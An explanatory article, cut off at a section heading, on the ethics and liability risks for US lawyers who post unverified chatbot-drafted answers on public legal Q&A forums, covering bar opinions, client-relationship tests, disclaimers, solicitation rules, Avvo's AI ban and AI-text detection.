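# Professional risk for lawyers who post AI-drafted answers to legal questions, and how bar rules treat unverified AI output

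## Legal question forums, chatbots and the ways a lawyer can be held to account

A public legal forum is a website where members of the public post legal questions and lawyers answer them publicly. Avvo Q&A and Justia Ask A Lawyer are two of the best-known in the United States. The lawyers answer under their own names, usually without having met the person who asked. Some now draft their answers with a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that is not built for legal research. These chatbots write fluent legal prose but sometimes get the law wrong. A lawyer who posts a wrong answer may have to deal with a licensing authority, a reader who relied on it, an insurer or the website's operator, and each applies a different test.

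### How the forums work and what they reward

Avvo tells lawyers in its marketing that it receives more than 1,000 immigration questions a week, 600 on family law, 500 on criminal defense and 300 on personal injury, and that readers look at over 10,000 personal injury answers a day. The figures are undated, but if they are accurate, people read more than 200 personal injury answers for each new question. Most readers of an answer are therefore not the person who asked, and the lawyer has never seen the facts of their cases.

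According to Justia, users of its forum submit a question, describe the circumstances and pick a practice area. Lawyers browse the open questions by state and subject, or sign up for email alerts, and post brief answers. The main reason Justia gives lawyers for doing this unpaid is marketing. The lawyer's photograph and contact details appear beside the answer, which is also shown on the lawyer's page in Justia's directory. Each answer earns points, and upvotes from users and other lawyers earn more. The points decide a lawyer's place on leaderboards, most of them organized by state and practice area, which Justia displays around the site and in its newsletter. Askers can get an email when a reply comes in, so Justia advises lawyers that answering first may give them an edge over competitors. Old answers generally stay on the site, where search engines can find them for years.

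Justia's staff also review answers and place the better ones higher. Justia illustrates the ranking with four replies to a hypothetical chef who wants to register a trademark for a logo. The worst is "Hire an attorney." The best is several paragraphs of plain English that mention state, federal and foreign registration, link to the trademark office's pages, warn about infringement and invite the chef to get in touch. This format is typical of chatbots, which can produce such a reply in seconds, in any practice area, at any hour. The points system rewards that combination of speed, volume and polish. Justia's description of a good answer covers concision, clarity and useful links but does not mention accuracy.

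Other sites set different terms. Avvo bans AI content. Super Lawyers opens its *Ask a Lawyer forum* only to lawyers who pay for a premium profile. It asks them to be accurate and current and to avoid speculation, and it sets a minimum of 100 words, which gives them another small reason to draft with AI. On Lawyers.com, according to Martindale-Hubbell's *Ask A Lawyer*, a lawyer who answers a question receives any contact details the asker supplied, for a follow-up call.

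The forums also try to limit the legal effect of an answer. On one of its leaderboards, *Top Lawyers Answering Legal Questions (2024)* (2024), Justia states that using the site does not create an attorney–client relationship and that no response is legal advice. It also tells users not to act on an answer without consulting a lawyer admitted where they live. This is in tension with Justia's advice to lawyers that a reply telling the user only to consult a lawyer is a poor one.

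### Chatbots, legal research tools and invented law

Lawyers have taken up generative AI quickly. In 8am's *2026 Legal Industry Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells software to law firms, 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 36% of the roughly 1,300 respondents were paralegals or administrative staff, so the 69% figure does not describe lawyers alone. The survey was conducted in September and October 2025, and the share is probably higher now. Solo practitioners made up 45% of respondents, and another 38% came from firms of two to five lawyers. More than half said that their firm offered no training in responsible use and planned none. Among users of general-purpose tools, 58% did general research with them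 and 22% produced marketing material. LawNext does not list forum answers among the uses, so the number of lawyers who post chatbot drafts is unknown.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of text. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct fragment more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any passage plausibly. Developers then train it to answer questions, using examples and ratings of good replies. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

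A language model's basic process for generating text does not include looking up the law. It may reproduce a famous provision word for word because the training text repeated it thousands of times, but garble an obscure one. Case citations are especially prone to error because they follow a rigid pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of reports, a page and a year. A model that has learned the pattern can fill it with plausible names and numbers, and nothing in the basic process checks whether the case exists. AI output that states something false or invented as fact is usually called a hallucination. The term also covers subtler errors, such as citing a real case for a holding it does not contain, or giving a general rule as the answer where an exception governs. Looking up an invented case exposes the error, but a misapplied general rule is harder to catch because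 a lawyer who looks it up will find that the rule exists.

Legal research tools such as Westlaw and Lexis search databases of real cases and statutes that their publishers maintain. A companion service called a citator shows whether a case or statute is still good law. Many of these products now have an AI answering feature that uses retrieval, meaning the system finds documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Retrieval gives the model real authorities to cite, with links the lawyer can follow. The model can still misdescribe those authorities, and the search may miss the statute that decides the question.

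The contrast is less sharp now that general-purpose chatbots can search the web before they answer. But a search of the open web may turn up a superseded statute or another lawyer's mistaken forum post. Error rates vary with the model and the kind of question, and with either design a lawyer still needs to verify the output by independently checking it against the sources of law.

### A fall on a New York City sidewalk

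Suppose a person trips on a broken sidewalk in New York City on March 5, 2026, and is hurt. Three weeks later, the person asks on a forum how long they have to sue. A lawyer enters the question into a chatbot, gets a draft answer of three years, and posts it without checking it.

Three years is the ordinary limit for personal injury suits under section 214 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules, as the New York State Senate's *Actions to be commenced within three years* shows. It would also be the right answer for falls on many of the city's sidewalks, because the owner of the adjoining property has generally been liable for sidewalk defects instead of the city since September 14, 2003, as New York Civil Practice's *Liability for sidewalk defects* (2024) explains. But the city can still be liable beside a one-, two- or three-family home that is purely residential and at least partly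 owner-occupied, according to Justia's *Liability Of Real Property Owner For Failure To Maintain Sidewalk* (2006), an old copy of the city's code. This fall happened outside such a house, and the claim is against the city.

Claims against a city have much shorter deadlines. Section 50-e of the General Municipal Law requires a sworn written notice within 90 days after the claim arises (New York State Senate, *Notice of claim*, 2026). Section 50-i requires the injured person to wait at least 30 days after serving the notice before suing, and to sue within one year and 90 days of the event (New York State Senate, *Presentation of tort claims; commencement of actions*). The New York City Comptroller (2026), whose office receives these notices, gives both deadlines in a free booklet for claimants.

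| Step | Last day for this fall |
|---|---|
| Notice of claim to the city | June 3, 2026 |
| Lawsuit against the city | June 3, 2027 |
| Lawsuit, according to the posted answer | March 5, 2029 |

A court may allow a late notice, and must consider in particular whether the city learned the essential facts in time. It cannot extend the period for notice past the deadline for the lawsuit. A reader who trusts the post will therefore wrongly believe, for 21 months from June 4, 2027, that there is still time to sue. Even a claim that meets both deadlines may fail because, according to the Comptroller, the city is generally not liable for a defect it did not cause and had no prior notice of.

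### Who can hold the lawyer to account

Five things can happen to a lawyer over AI-drafted work, and a different body decides each.

| Consequence | Who decides | What the decision-maker must find |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, from reprimand to disbarment | A court or a regulator | The lawyer broke a conduct rule |
| Court sanction, such as a fine or the other side's fees | The judge in a pending case | The lawyer misbehaved in that case, for instance by citing an invented decision |
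| Malpractice damages | A civil court, unless the parties settle | The lawyer owed this person a duty, fell short of reasonable care and so caused a loss |
| Loss of insurance cover | The insurer, then a court if the lawyer contests it | The policy does not reach the claim, or excludes it |
| Removal from the platform | The site's operator | The lawyer broke the site's terms |

A lawyer can be disciplined even if no one lost money. If the person in the sidewalk example distrusted the post and hired a lawyer within the 90 days, they could still file a complaint. The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), part of a template for disciplinary procedure, treats these proceedings as neither civil nor criminal and requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil suit. States can depart from the template, and New York accepts the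 lower standard. New York also divides the work among the four regional branches of its Appellate Division, so treatment can vary with the location of a lawyer's main office, according to LawCatalog's *NY Attorney Discipline*. The introduction to the New York State Bar Association's *New York Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) lists willfulness, seriousness and the lawyer's past record among the factors that determine whether a violation leads to a penalty and how severe it is.

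Most of the publicity about lawyers and chatbots has come from sanctions, which judges impose for conduct in litigation. A forum post is not a court filing, and no judge presides over it.

A malpractice claim, unlike discipline, requires a loss. It also requires a duty of care, which a lawyer does not ordinarily owe to every stranger who reads a website. The New York State Bar Association explains that law outside the conduct rules determines whether a client-lawyer relationship exists, and the answer can depend on the facts. Breaking a conduct rule does not automatically give anyone a right to sue, though a court may treat the violation as evidence that the lawyer fell below the proper standard. The time limit for a malpractice suit against a New York lawyer is also three years, under the same section 214 that misled the chatbot's user.

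If an insurer declines to cover a claim, the claim can still proceed, and the lawyer must pay any damages personally. Coverage can depend on where the lawyer answered. ABA Free Legal Answers, a volunteer service of the American Bar Association, includes malpractice insurance for the guidance lawyers give on it. Justia disclaims all liability to people who rely on its forum. A site like Justia's can remove a lawyer without a hearing. Removal doesn't affect the lawyer's licence, but it can eliminate the visibility that the lawyer was answering questions to get.

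### Which texts bind a lawyer

The American Bar Association, a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind nobody until a state adopts them. Every state now has some version with local changes; California was the last to adopt one, in November 2018. The state's version governs disciplinary cases. In New York, the Appellate Division adopts the rules and amends them by joint order, as it did on May 27, 2026, according to the New York Courts' *Joint Appellate Rules Governing Attorneys*.

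The comments printed under each rule explain it and give examples, but they have less authority than the rule itself. New York's Appellate Division has never adopted them, and a rule controls where a comment conflicts with it, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Professional Standards* page. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) includes comments for convenience only, and the court repeated in August 2022 that it had not approved them. The Nebraska Judicial Branch and the New York bar both state that comments "do not add obligations to the Rules". In *No Comment*, Raymond argues that the comments to the Model Rules have grown longer and harder to follow, and that they mix mandatory with advisory wording in a way that obscures their role.

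An ethics opinion is a bar committee's interpretation of how the rules apply to a situation, and it is usually advisory. Disciplinary authorities charge lawyers with breaking a rule, not with ignoring an opinion. A court may still find the committee's reasoning persuasive, and a lawyer who followed an opinion has a reasonable defense to a complaint. But when a committee writes that lawyers must check a chatbot's output, the duty comes from the rule the committee is interpreting, as adopted in the lawyer's own state.

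## Ethics opinions on answering strangers' legal questions online

Bar committees began advising lawyers about online answers in the mid-1990s, when lawyers were joining chat rooms, bulletin boards and email discussion lists. Most committees that have considered the practice let lawyers give general information, but they disagree about what happens when a lawyer answers a question about a person's own problem. Most of the opinions are 15 or more years old, and some interpret rules that states have since replaced, so they are a better guide to how committees reason than to any state's current rules.

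Before the D.C. Bar's ethics committee adopted *Ethics Opinion 316* in July 2002, one of its members surveyed websites where lawyers chatted live with the public. Some were free, and one charged $15 for a chat of up to 30 minutes. The message board in the North Carolina State Bar's 2000 Formal Ethics Opinion 3 is closer to a modern public legal forum. A maker of telecommunications switches ran the board on its website and planned to pay a law firm to answer visitors' questions about federal regulation. Answers would not appear immediately, and the lawyers would have no contact with the askers by phone or in person. North Carolina's committee approved the plan, as long as the lawyers made clear their relationship with the asker and how limited their information was.

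### General information and legal advice

The D.C. committee defined legal information as discussion of legal principles and trends, such as a lawyer might include in a speech or newspaper article. It defined legal advice as a recommendation tailored to one person's circumstances.

It illustrated the difference with a real exchange from a public chat room. A visitor from the United Kingdom was in the United States on a visa waiver that would expire on September 8, 2001. The visitor was homeless, said an abusive husband had told them not to return, and asked for help. A lawyer replied that, based on these statements, the visitor appeared to be in lawful status, might want to apply for a student or work visa, and would probably have to leave the country to get a student visa. The committee suggested that the lawyer instead say that people on unexpired visa waivers are generally in status but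 often find it difficult to change that status, and that some of them explore student or work visas. The lawyer would then say that they could not advise on the visitor's own situation and offer a consultation.

Both replies contain nearly the same law. A skeptic could call the difference cosmetic, since in both cases the lawyer has read the facts and picked the law that fits them. The committee claimed only that the rewritten version makes it "more clear" that the lawyer is not giving advice.

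The State Bar of New Mexico's *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), on email lists and message boards, contrasts two questions. The first is about the pros and cons of a limited liability company compared with a corporation, which a lawyer can answer in general terms, much as at a seminar. The second comes from someone who has borrowed money from their partnership without telling the partners and asks what to do now. This is harder to answer because it contains a damaging admission, and any useful answer will concern what this person should do.

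The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 10-457, issued in August 2010, covers law firm websites, including those that invite questions. Michael Tonsing, in The Federal Lawyer (2011), quotes its statement that "no exact line can be drawn between legal information and legal advice". The distinction depends on both context and content. According to Ezel's *Do the ethics rules limit what I can put*, a legal research company's summary of the opinion, answering a question about the reader's own circumstances looks like advice, while discussing a hypothetical generally does not.

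The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 899* (2011) addresses whether a lawyer may tell someone who asks in a chat room that the time limit for suing a lawyer for malpractice in New York is three years. The opinion compares online answers to writing for publication. It allows them if lawyers give no individual advice and caution readers not to solve their own problems with what they read.

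A general answer about the fall on the New York City sidewalk would explain that injury suits in New York usually have a three-year limit, but that claims against a city have much shorter deadlines, including 90 days to serve a notice of claim. A lawyer who wrote "You have until June 3 to serve notice on the city" would be giving advice.

A lawyer who wrote only that the usual limit is three years would be giving permitted general information, but would still mislead a person with a claim against the city. The New York committee quoted a comment to the state's rules that says slight changes in the facts may call for materially different advice. To find out which deadline applies, a lawyer would have to ask where the person fell and who owns the adjoining house. But the D.C. committee advises lawyers who want to avoid acquiring a client not to ask for such specifics. The distinction between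 general information and specific advice therefore helps lawyers avoid acquiring clients more than it protects readers from relying on wrong answers.

### When an answer makes the asker a client

According to the D.C. committee, most courts agree that a person can become a client without a fee or a formal agreement. In *Kurtenbach v. TeKippe* (1977), the Iowa Supreme Court considered whether the person sought advice, whether the advice was within the lawyer's field of competence, and whether the lawyer directly or implicitly agreed to give it. Many courts look instead at what the person reasonably expected and relied on. In *Togstad* (Minnesota, 1980), a lawyer told a person that they did not seem to have a case, offered to discuss it with a partner, and never called back. The person relied on this and stopped looking for a lawyer, and the court held that the person had become a client.

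A tailored forum answer could satisfy either test. The asker has sought advice, and a lawyer who replies with a recommendation has arguably agreed to give it.

The strictest committees treat an attorney-client relationship as close to automatic when a lawyer gives personalized advice online. In *Opinion No. 96-10* (1996), the Illinois State Bar Association's committee warned lawyers who might give such advice in chat groups that the recipients "are the lawyer's clients, with the benefits and burdens of that relationship". (The association's website dates the opinion to May 1996, but it cites an article from February 1997, and other committees date it to May 16, 1997.) The committee was extending a 1994 opinion that treated callers to a telephone advice service as the law firm's clients. Read literally, the warning could cover everyone who sees a personalized answer, but the telephone analogy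 suggests that the committee had only the askers in mind.

Kentucky's committee cited the Illinois opinion in its Ethics Opinion E-403, according to the State Bar of New Mexico. Arizona's committee concluded in Opinion 97-04 that lawyers should "probably not" answer specific questions in chat rooms. According to the D.C. Bar's notes, it was concerned that lawyers could not screen for conflicts of interest and would put confidentiality at risk. New Mexico's committee agreed with the general conclusion of all three opinions that answering specific questions probably creates a client relationship.

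Other committees treat the risk of forming a client relationship as a matter of degree. The Vermont Bar Association's *Advisory Ethics Opinion 2000-04* (2000) concerns a lawyer who invited website visitors to submit questions and published short answers. The committee wrote that the risk grows as the lawyer tailors email replies to specific facts, and as the conversation approaches real time. The New York committee wrote only that a lawyer who gives individual advice in public "might" be establishing a relationship, though it told lawyers not to give such advice.

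North Carolina's committee was the most lenient. Its sample disclaimer covers a response to "the specific question" and states that the asker has not become a client. But the committee acknowledged that this statement is not conclusive, because substantive law determines whether the asker is a client.

These positions are closer than their wording suggests. The D.C. committee left the question to state law, but it described its conclusion about specific advice as consistent with Illinois's. The D.C. approach is easier to defend, because an ethics committee cannot settle a question that belongs to the courts. Still, the Illinois position is safer for a lawyer to assume, because a lawyer about to post a tailored answer does not know which court might later consider it or what the asker will claim to have expected.

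### Duties to clients and prospective clients

The lawyer's duties depend on how far the exchange has gone.

| Who the asker is | What the lawyer owes them under the conduct rules |
|---|---|
| A member of the public who received a general answer | Statements that are not false or misleading |
| A prospective client, who has consulted the lawyer about possibly hiring them | Confidentiality, and in some cases a refusal to act for the other side |
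| A client | Competence, diligence, communication, confidentiality and freedom from conflicts of interest |

Model Rule 1.18, which the American Bar Association added in 2002, covers prospective clients. With limited exceptions, a lawyer may not use or reveal what a prospective client told them. If the information could significantly harm that person, the lawyer may not represent an opponent in the same or a substantially related matter. The person's informed consent can lift this prohibition. In some cases, screening the affected lawyer from the firm's work on the matter can also lift it. The blog post *ABA publishes new Formal Ethics Opinion on conflicts of interest* (2024) reports that the association addressed the subject again in March 2024 in Formal Opinion 510, which uses the term "disqualifying information".

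The ABA Journal's *Websites May Trigger Unforeseen Ethics Obligations to Prospective Clients* gives the example of a cashier who loses a job at a warehouse store, finds several employment lawyers online and emails them an account of the dispute, with correspondence attached. One of the lawyers already represents the store. Any duties that lawyer owes the cashier depend largely on what the lawyer's website invited visitors to send. Under Formal Opinion 10-457, if a lawyer uses a website to ask for details about a possible representation, a visitor who submits them starts a discussion under Rule 1.18. If the site only lists contact details, the visitor's message doesn't start a discussion, though the lawyer's reply may.

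Someone who posts a question on a public legal forum has usually not discussed hiring any particular lawyer. That can change in one message or follow-up call, and by then the lawyer may already have advised a person whose name they did not know. In the D.C. committee's view, a lawyer must deal with conflicts of interest before giving advice that would create a client relationship. This duty is very hard to meet on a forum because a lawyer cannot reliably check an anonymous username for conflicts.

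Lawyers owe clients full competence in even the shortest representation. A lawyer and client can limit the work to one question, but they cannot agree to a lower standard of care. The D.C. committee cited an illustration from the *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential summary of American case law. In it, a lawyer who knows little tax law charges less than tax lawyers do and asks occasional tax clients to waive the requirement of reasonable competence. The waiver is invalid even if the clients agree freely and benefit from the low price. The committee thought the illustration might suit some chat room exchanges. It also fits a lawyer who uses a chatbot to answer questions in fields they do not know.

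### How far a disclaimer helps

A lawyer can use a disclaimer to tell visitors, before any individual exchange begins, that a question is public, that the lawyer will not keep it confidential and that a general answer may not fit their case. According to the ABA Journal, California's committee concluded in 2005 that a lawyer may invite people to send information through a website without owing them confidentiality if a clear disclaimer says so. Under Formal Opinion 10-457, a disclaimer must be reasonably understandable and not misleading, and visitors must be likely to see it before they proceed.

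Courts look at what the lawyer and the asker did, so a disclaimer carries little weight if the lawyer then gives advice. The American Bar Association's committee wrote, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *Beware of Fact-Specific E-Mail Discussion, Says ABA Ethics Opinion*, that a disclaimer may be "undercut if the lawyer acts or communicates contrary to its warning". New Mexico's committee agreed that a disclaimer may be undercut by any statement that would suggest to a reasonable person that a lawyer-client relationship exists. The D.C. committee drew on a study by the law professor Catherine Lanctot, who argued in 1999 that click-through disclaimers may fail when a consumer asks for advice on their own situation and a lawyer provides it. Lanctot relied partly on opinions about pay-per-call telephone lines, including one from 1993 in which a Kansas committee concluded that a lawyer who runs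 such a line enters into a client relationship with the caller and cannot avoid it by disclaimer.

The D.C. committee suggested that if a disclaimer misled a visitor about the lawyer's liability, the visitor might argue that the lawyer had broken the rule against misleading communications. The committee also doubted that a client could waive the right to confidentiality with a click, because a valid waiver requires the lawyer to explain what the client is giving up.

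Forum operators still write very broad disclaimers. A Martindale-Hubbell page, *South Carolina Recent Legal Answers from Lawyers*, tells users that they are not prospective clients of any lawyer who responds, and that answers are neither confidential nor legal advice. Further down, the page invites them to "Get legal advice from South Carolina lawyers." An asker who later claimed to have expected legal advice could point to that sentence.

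The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 12-03* (2012) concerns JustAnswer, a site where people pay for answers from professionals the site calls "experts". Bloomberg Law's *Legal Q&A Websites May Be Permissible, But Certain Features Taint ‘JustAnswer.com’* (2012) reports that the committee did not object to legal information sites in general, provided that lawyers give only general information and caution users against relying on it without a fuller consultation. But the committee told lawyers not to take part in JustAnswer. Its objections included buried disclaimers meant to deny a client relationship, according to Ezel's *South Carolina Bar Ethics Opinions*. A lawyer therefore has to check the site's wording as well as the answer.

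The Vermont committee knew of no opinion or court decision upholding or rejecting a lawyer's website disclaimer. It would not assure the lawyer who had asked that the disclaimers would work, but recommended using them anyway. That is sensible advice for a general answer, where the lawyer's conduct is consistent with the disclaimer, but a lawyer who gives a fact-specific answer should assume that the disclaimer will not help much.

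### Soliciting the asker

Most lawyers answer forum questions to find clients, which makes the rules on solicitation relevant. Solicitation roughly means approaching a particular person to offer legal services for pay. States have long restricted it in person and by telephone, because a trained advocate can pressure someone who is upset or in a hurry.

Ethics committees split over whether the restrictions on in-person solicitation also apply to live chat. The State Bar of Michigan's *RI-276* (1996) applied the in-person rules to interactive electronic communication, and committees in Florida, Utah, Virginia and West Virginia reached similar results. Arizona's committee disagreed because chat lacks the "confrontation and immediacy" of a meeting and the person can choose not to respond. North Carolina's committee decided that the message board it reviewed did not involve solicitation, since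 the asker makes the first contact.

California's committee considered a similar question in Formal Opinion 2004-166, reproduced in Ezel's *Can a California lawyer post in an Internet chat room*. A personal injury lawyer finds a chat room where victims of a recent disaster and their families support one another. After watching for a while, the lawyer offers to answer questions, hoping to gain a paying client. The committee decided that this was not "solicitation", because the state's rule covered only contact in person or by telephone, and lawyers were entitled to rely on its wording. But the lawyer had still broken a separate ban on intrusive communications, because people had come for emotional support and did not expect a lawyer looking for work. The committee added that the same conduct would not be intrusive in a chat room about victims' legal rights. A public legal forum is much closer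 to that kind of chat room. California has since replaced the rule.

The New York lawyer who asked about deadlines also wanted to add, "Please call me at the following number as soon as possible". The committee did not allow this in a chat room, reasoning that a legal question is not a request to hire a lawyer and that everyone else in the room would see the pitch. If someone asks the lawyer to take their case, the lawyer may give contact details and send a proposal privately. A later New York opinion, from 2015, allows a lawyer to respond to a post asking lawyers to get in touch, in the way the post invites, according to Ezel's *NY State Bar Ethics Opinion 1049*.

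Justia's model answer to the chef with the trademark question and the D.C. committee's rewritten visa answer both end by inviting the person to make contact. In a New York chat room in 2011, that invitation could have been improper. It is less clear whether the restriction also covered forums where replies arrive hours later, because New York's rule applied to "real-time or interactive" communication, which its comments said included chat rooms but not ordinary websites. In 2018, the American Bar Association narrowed Model Rule 7.3 to restrict only live person-to-person contact, and a comment excludes chat rooms and other written messages that people can easily disregard. Not all states have adopted that change.

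### Answering across state lines

A lawyer needs a license to practice in a state, and Model Rule 5.5 forbids practicing there in violation of the state's rules. Friendly online advice to people in other states can "easily amount to the unauthorized practice of law", according to guidance from the American Inns of Court, an association of lawyers and judges. The New Mexico committee advised lawyers to find out where the asker is before replying. The law firm in the North Carolina opinion avoided the problem by answering only questions of federal law, but its lawyers still had to state where they were licensed so as not to mislead anyone.

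The distinction between information and advice also helps with questions from other states. An Ohio lawyer who explains in general terms how New York's deadlines work is doing something close to writing an article, but one who tells a particular New Yorker when to serve notice is applying New York law to that person's claim. Browsing a forum by state makes it easier for lawyers to answer questions only from states where they are licensed. But some askers live outside the state where their dispute arose, and a chatbot will draft an answer under any state's law as readily as under the lawyer's own.

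### Opinions since 2020

Recent opinions on forum answers are scarce. The closest, Texas Opinion 702 (2024), relaxes the state ethics committee's 1992 position that it was improper for a lawyer at a public seminar to answer laypeople's questions about their specific problems. The committee called its earlier statement "overbroad" and concluded that no Texas rule prohibits a lawyer from answering an audience's questions during an educational presentation, including questions about how the law applies to specific facts. When the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month November 2024* (2024) tested readers on the subject, only 36% of 462 responses were correct.

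Opinion 702 would help a Texas lawyer who answers questions after a talk. It is weaker support for answers on a public legal forum, where there may be no presentation and the lawyer is often trying to rise on the leaderboard. Even if no rule forbids a specific answer, the asker may become a client.

Wisconsin's committee advised that whether an attorney-client relationship exists depends on how things look "from the eyes of the prospective client", and it recommended short, plain disclaimers. This is consistent with the other opinions and adds no new rule. The opinion dates from 2018 or earlier, not early 2025. Daily Legal News published a column about it, *Creating attorney-client relationships online without meaning to* (2018), on November 16, 2018, though the newspaper's website displays a 2025 date above the column.

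### What changes when a chatbot drafts the answer

None of these opinions deals with a lawyer who posts a chatbot's draft. The American Bar Association's general guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512, covers the lawyer's duty to check such a draft. Who or what wrote the first version should not affect whether the asker becomes a client, because the tests concern what the lawyer posted and how the asker could reasonably understand it.

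A chatbot might still change what lawyers post. If a lawyer pastes in a question full of dates, places and grievances, a reply that uses those details is a likely continuation, and the people who rate replies during training presumably prefer ones that address the situation described. A chatbot may well begin its answer to the sidewalk question, "Because you fell on March 5, 2026, you have until March 5, 2029 to sue." That statement is advice under the D.C. committee's definition, and the deadline is wrong.

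This argument has limits. Lawyers were tailoring their answers long before chatbots existed, as the 2001 visa exchange shows, because people ask for tailored answers. A lawyer can also tell the chatbot to state the general rule and its main exceptions without referring to the asker's facts. A chatbot could probably turn the original visa answer into something like the committee's version in seconds. The argument is also based on how chatbots work, not on any count of what lawyers post. It is most convincing for lawyers who paste in the whole question and post whatever comes back, who are also the least likely to notice that a draft has crossed the line. A closing sentence that tells the reader to consult a lawyer is another disclaimer, with the same weakness as the others.

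2Civility's *4 ethical tips when adding chat to your law firm website*, published by the Illinois Supreme Court's Commission on Professionalism, says a legal chatbot on a firm's own site must stick to information and may not recommend how to proceed. A lawyer's name on a forum answer suggests that someone entitled to give advice has considered the question, which is untrue if the lawyer posted an AI draft without reading it.

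Confidentiality is a small concern as long as the lawyer works only from the public question. The New Mexico committee observed that someone who posts on an open list has already disclosed the information. Pasting the question into a chatbot gives the company that runs it only what the forum has already published. The committee added that askers may misunderstand how public a forum is, and that lawyers should not draw out more information. The lawyer also has to be careful if the asker later becomes a client. The Vermont committee noted that the duty of confidentiality covers information the lawyer acquired before the relationship began.

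If the person who fell emails the lawyer privately the next day to ask about hiring them, that person becomes a prospective client. Suppose the email includes a hospital record and mentions several drinks on the evening of the fall, which could help the city's defense. Pasting that email into a chatbot sends it to an outside company. Whether this counts as revealing the information depends partly on the company's terms and on who can see the text.

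The ABA's *Formal Opinion 511* (2024) addresses a related situation, in which lawyers seek help with a case from other lawyers in an online discussion group. Ezel's *Can a lawyer post a question or comment about a current matter* explains that they need the client's informed consent if readers would be reasonably likely to identify the client or the situation, even when the lawyer presents the case as a hypothetical. A chatbot company is less likely than a group of local lawyers to recognize the people in a dispute. But removing the person's name from the email may not be enough, because the original question is still on the forum with the same date and sidewalk, and anyone who saw both could match them.

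The lawyer must also keep the private facts out of the public thread. If both messages are in the same chatbot conversation, the chatbot may combine them in its next draft, and a lawyer who posts that draft could reveal the drinking.

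## Posting chatbot text under a lawyer's name: platform bans, honesty and advertising rules

On Avvo, a lawyer may not post a chatbot's draft even after checking every word. Under Avvo's *Community Guidelines*, last updated on November 7, 2025, anyone who posts content asserts that it is original and was not generated by an automated tool such as AI. If Avvo decides "in our sole discretion" that a post came from such a tool, it rejects or removes the post and may temporarily suspend or permanently ban the poster. The clause also covers people who ask questions or review lawyers, but lawyers risk more than their accounts, because a false assertion may also break their professional conduct rules.

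Avvo does not define "generated". The word clearly covers an answer copied from a chatbot and pasted into the site. It probably doesn't cover an answer that a lawyer writes after using a chatbot to find the relevant statute. It is less clear whether the word covers a chatbot draft that the lawyer half rewrites, or a lawyer's own answer that a chatbot shortens. A cautious lawyer would assume that Avvo prohibits both, since Avvo has reserved the decision for itself.

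Some of Avvo's other rules affect typical chatbot drafts. Avvo bars invitations such as "call me" and removes contact details from answers, so the friendly last line of Justia's model reply to the chef would break its rules. It also removes answers that do not specifically address the question, and warns lawyers about pasting the same answer under several questions. These last two rules are in some tension with the ethics opinions under which lawyers should keep to general information. A lawyer can satisfy both Avvo's rules and the opinions by explaining the law on the kind of problem described, with its exceptions, without telling the asker what to do.

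### Other sites, and what a ban does

Super Lawyers does not mention AI in its advice to lawyers who answer questions. It asks them to give general information instead of personalized advice, and tells them not to direct people to take specific actions. A chatbot draft could meet both conditions, but a lawyer who posts it unread cannot know whether it does.

Justia's leaderboards evidently rank lawyers by recent activity, so a newcomer who posted chatbot drafts for a few weeks could overtake people who have answered questions for years. In Justia's *Top Lawyers Answering Legal Questions (December, 2025)* (2025), the lawyer in 17th place had 635 points and an all-time total of 336,952, while the lawyer in 20th place had 577 points and an all-time total of only 2,759.

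Volunteers moderate Stack Exchange's law site and Reddit's legal advice forum, where most people answer under usernames. A lawyer who posts there under a pseudonym gains little professional credit, so the lawyer has less reason to post AI text and it is harder to argue that the post is advertising. Moderators can restrict AI text on their own forum, so a lawyer needs to check each forum's current rules.

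Martindale-Avvo, the company behind Avvo, is more relaxed about AI on law firms' own websites. Its undated marketing article *Is AI content legal on law firm websites?* suggests that most marketers might use AI for outlines and drafts and rely on people to check the facts and finish the text. The company presumably treats the two cases differently because poor AI text on a firm's own site mainly damages the firm, while Avvo needs readers to believe that lawyers wrote the answers on its forum.

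Some evidence on the effects of a ban comes from Stack Overflow, a programming forum in the same network as Stack Exchange's law site, which banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. *Unraveling the Impact* compared how answers changed there and on a Reddit programming forum over the same period. Relative to the Reddit answers, Stack Overflow's became longer, more complex and more positive in tone after the ban, and they received more upvotes. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and the number of first-time contributors appears to have fallen. The paper also reports an experiment with 440 participants, in which people tried harder to display their knowledge when a site restricted AI.

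Volume might fall on a legal forum too, but quality is less certain to improve, because upvotes are a poor measure of legal accuracy. A programmer can test suggested code by running it, but someone who reads that they have three years to sue may not find out that the answer was wrong until the deadline has passed.

### Detecting AI text

Avvo can only remove the AI text it detects, and its guidelines don't explain how it detects that text or how often it makes mistakes. Many automated detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, since models tend to choose likely words. Conventional legal prose is also predictable. Thousands of lawyers have written "The statute of limitations for personal injury is generally three years" almost word for word, and a detector may have trouble telling whether a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it. Editing makes AI text harder to detect, so a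 ban is likely to catch careless users more often than careful ones. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, though both detectors and chatbots have changed a lot since then.

Even a fairly good detector can produce many false accusations if most lawyers write their own answers. Suppose chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, and a hypothetical detector flags 80% of the AI answers and 5% of the human ones. It would flag 80 AI answers and 45 human ones, so 36% of the flagged answers would come from lawyers who followed the rules. If chatbots wrote half of the answers, the same detector would flag 400 AI answers and 25 human ones, and only 6% of the flags would be wrong.

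Lawyers who write their own answers can keep dated drafts as evidence, although Avvo does not promise to look at them. Avvo can remove a post on suspicion, so a removal is weak evidence of dishonesty in a disciplinary case. A bar investigator would do better to ask the lawyer how they wrote the answer and request any chatbot records. Model Rule 8.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact in a disciplinary matter, so lying to the investigator could turn a minor complaint into a serious one.

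### Whether breaking a ban is dishonest

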